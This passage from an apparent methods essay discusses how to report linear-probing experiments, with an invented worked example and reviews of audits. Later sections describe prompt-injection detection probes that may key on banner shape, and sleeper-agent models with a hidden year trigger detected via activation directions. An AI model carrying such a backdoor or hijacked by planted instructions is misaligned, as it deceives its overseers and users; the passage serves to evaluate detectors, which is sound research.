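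General advice on seeds needs adapting for probing experiments. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends at least ten seeds per configuration, and 30 for a small effect. Ten initialisations of a converged linear probe would satisfy this rule without measuring any uncertainty.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher probes layer 8 of a language model for whether a noun refers to something alive. The probe is linear, the two labels are equally common, and the researcher chose the layer before seeing any scores. The main dataset is news text and the second is fiction.

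| Measurement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 |
| Trained model | 0.86 |
| Trained model, shuffled labels | 0.50 |
| Trained model, control task | 0.71 |
| 20 untrained models, average | 0.81 |
| 20 untrained models, highest | 0.83 |
| Trained model, second dataset | 0.68 |

With shuffled labels, the probe is at chance, so there is no sign of a leak. On the control task, it gets 0.71 by memorising an arbitrary label for each noun. Its selectivity is

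0.86 − 0.71 = 0.15

Some of the 0.86 may therefore come from memorised nouns, though the control can't measure how much. If the researcher had subtracted the shuffled-label score instead, the difference would have been 0.36. *E02 — Linear Probe* defines the control as random labels or an unrelated variable and doesn't specify whether each word keeps its label, so the same probe would pass E02's threshold of 0.3 with shuffled labels and fail with a control task.

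The gain from training is

0.86 − 0.81 = 0.05

The untrained models already reach 0.31 of the 0.36 by which the trained model beats chance. None of the 20 matches the trained model, so

p = (1 + 0)/(20 + 1) = 1/21 ≈ 0.048

This is the lowest p-value that 20 copies can give. It would have been the same if the trained model had scored 0.84 or 0.99, so the paper must report the gain of 0.05 alongside it. The p-value also doesn't account for the choice of test nouns, which all 21 models share. With 200 test nouns, the standard error of the 0.86 score would be about 0.025, so the paper should give an interval for the difference between the models on the same nouns.

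It would be a mistake to add the 0.15 and the 0.05 and attribute 0.20 to learned knowledge of living things, because both are differences from the same 0.86 and the probes on the untrained models can memorise nouns too.

If the fiction labels are also balanced, the probe keeps half of its margin over chance on fiction. To interpret the 0.68, the researcher should test the untrained models' probes on the fiction too. The gain from training would be larger than on news if those probes averaged 0.60, but there would be no gain if they averaged 0.70. Training a new probe on fiction would show whether the drop comes from poor transfer or from harder text.

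These numbers support a sentence like this:

> A linear probe on layer 8 of this model predicts whether a noun in news text refers to something alive with an accuracy of 0.86 (chance is 0.50). This is 0.15 higher than its accuracy on the control task and 0.05 higher than the average for 20 untrained copies of the model (p ≈ 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 copies). Without retraining, the probe's accuracy on fiction is 0.68.

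These results don't support the claim that the model has learned the concept of a living thing. The researcher also hasn't run a surface baseline, and a classifier that sees only word endings and frequencies might reach 0.86 too. The researcher should report the missing baseline next to the result.

### Is leaving out controls the typical failure?

Many researchers complain about missing controls, but this doesn't show that omitting them is the typical failure of probing. Lan and colleagues list missing sanity checks, such as random models and scrambled labels, among four pitfalls of interpretability research in general, but the pitfall they name for probing specifically is mistaking correlation for causation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes missing null models as a serious problem, but a less fundamental one than non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations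 fit the evidence equally well. The truth probes that reversed on negated statements had this problem, and a comparison with an untrained network wouldn't have revealed it.

No published audit seems to count how often probing papers report a control task, an untrained model or the other items in the table. The closest is by Lin and Liu, who checked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They found no section devoted to these assumptions in their first ten papers, and two coders who then assessed 30 papers also found none. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 offered a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify it.

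This audit provides little evidence about probing. Only two of the first ten papers were about probing, and Lin and Liu chose the sample by hand, so they don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They couldn't have found an assumptions section in the main text, so the zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the zero out of ten. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all was low (κ = 0.26).

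Other audits cover neighbouring fields. In *The novelty exposed* (2026), two language models coded 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, drawn at random from 64, and found that four mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs. *NIPS* (2018), a review of machine-learning papers, found that the vast majority reported no uninformed baseline, the equivalent of always guessing the most common label. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of the interpretability tasks it examined, but this was mostly because code failed to run, and AI agents had produced some of the work. These findings make it plausible that probing papers often lack controls too, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

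We can't learn this from individual cases either, because studies like the one on SynFlowNet, where a control changed the conclusion, attract more attention than studies whose controls confirm the result. Some recent papers also concluded too much from a control, as Huq and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues did with shuffled labels. An audit that only counted omissions would give both papers credit for the control.

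A better audit would use a random sample of probing papers. The auditors would read each paper in full and record whether every claim has the controls it needs. If 60 of 100 papers lacked a needed control, the 95% confidence interval for the whole field would be roughly 50% to 70%. The auditors would then have to run the missing controls for some of those papers, because the harm depends on how often the controls would have changed the conclusion.

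### Dataset shortcuts and causal claims

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give an example where the dataset was the main problem. They probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, on recorded web-browsing tasks. The probe was supposed to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions on a page to hijack the model. For instructions in a visible banner, the probe's AUROC was 0.998.

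They then replaced the instructions with gibberish and kept the banner's size, position, font and colour. The probe distinguished pages with gibberish banners from clean pages about as well as it had detected the attacks. When they compared malicious banners with gibberish ones, the result was compatible with chance. The probe may therefore have learned only to detect a banner, which shuffling the labels couldn't have revealed.

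For attacks in the page's text, a classifier using four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, reached an AUROC of 1.000. The probe reached only 0.705 on one kind of text attack and 0.771 on another. The dataset therefore contained a shortcut, but the probe evidently didn't make full use of it. This baseline tests the dataset and isn't an alternative detector, because in real use nobody would have the clean version for comparison.

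The test set had only 20 attacked pages, and the researchers added these controls after seeing the 0.998 result, so they don't conclude that the probe ignores content. They would accept the claim that the probe distinguishes clean pages from this kind of attack on this dataset, but not the claim that it detects malicious content.

This case shows that the standard controls aren't enough, and that researchers sometimes have to design one for their own dataset. It doesn't show that shortcuts matter more than omission, because the gibberish banner is itself a control that the researchers could have left out.

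Baselines do not rule out unwarranted causal claims, because a probe can pass all of them without showing what the network uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes with accuracies of at least 0.999 at every layer of two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the activations along a single direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B, but changing them along one or several directions had no selective effect in BAGEL, even though probe accuracy was nearly the same in both models.

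The most harmful failure depends on how people use the result. A shortcut is worst in a deployed detector, where it leads to missed attacks or false alarms. For a claim about what training taught a network, leaving out the comparison with an untrained model can matter more, as it did for SynFlowNet. An unsupported causal claim could lead other researchers to study the wrong mechanism, but it is also the easiest failure to avoid, because a report can instead claim only that the property is decodable, which requires no intervention.

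### Cost, exploratory work and detectors

A minimum report does not have to take much computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most null models require no retraining of the network, that researchers can reuse stored activations for shuffles and error bars, and that 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Untrained copies do need new activations, but for many models these can be computed quickly. For example, running 10,000 sentences of 25 tokens through a model with 7 billion parameters takes 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, at about two operations per parameter and token. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second needs 35 seconds for this, or about 12 minutes for 20 copies.

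Labelling a second dataset, retraining the network and running causal tests at many layers take the most work. A paper can skip them if it claims only that the property can be decoded from one model on one dataset.

Exploratory work has a better case for an exemption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and Barez and colleagues consider probing most productive for generating hypotheses. A researcher who scans 40 layers for something worth studying shouldn't first have to train probes on 20 untrained copies of the model. But the exemption should end when a paper presents the result as a finding. Even during exploration, running a single shuffle and a word-count classifier takes minutes and can prevent weeks of work on a false lead.

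Researchers who judge probes only as detectors can argue that neither training nor mechanism matters as long as the probe works. Barez and colleagues give the example of sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger such as the year 2024 appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

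An untrained-model baseline would add little to the evaluation of this detector, but other comparisons would be useful. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the triggered activations lie so far from the rest that many directions would separate them. If so, random directions might do nearly as well, and the detector's performance would owe little to the question about danger. A text search for "2024" would also score perfectly, but only someone who already knew the trigger could write it, so a fair surface baseline uses only what a defender would know beforehand. As with lie detectors, the report also needs error rates at a fixed threshold.
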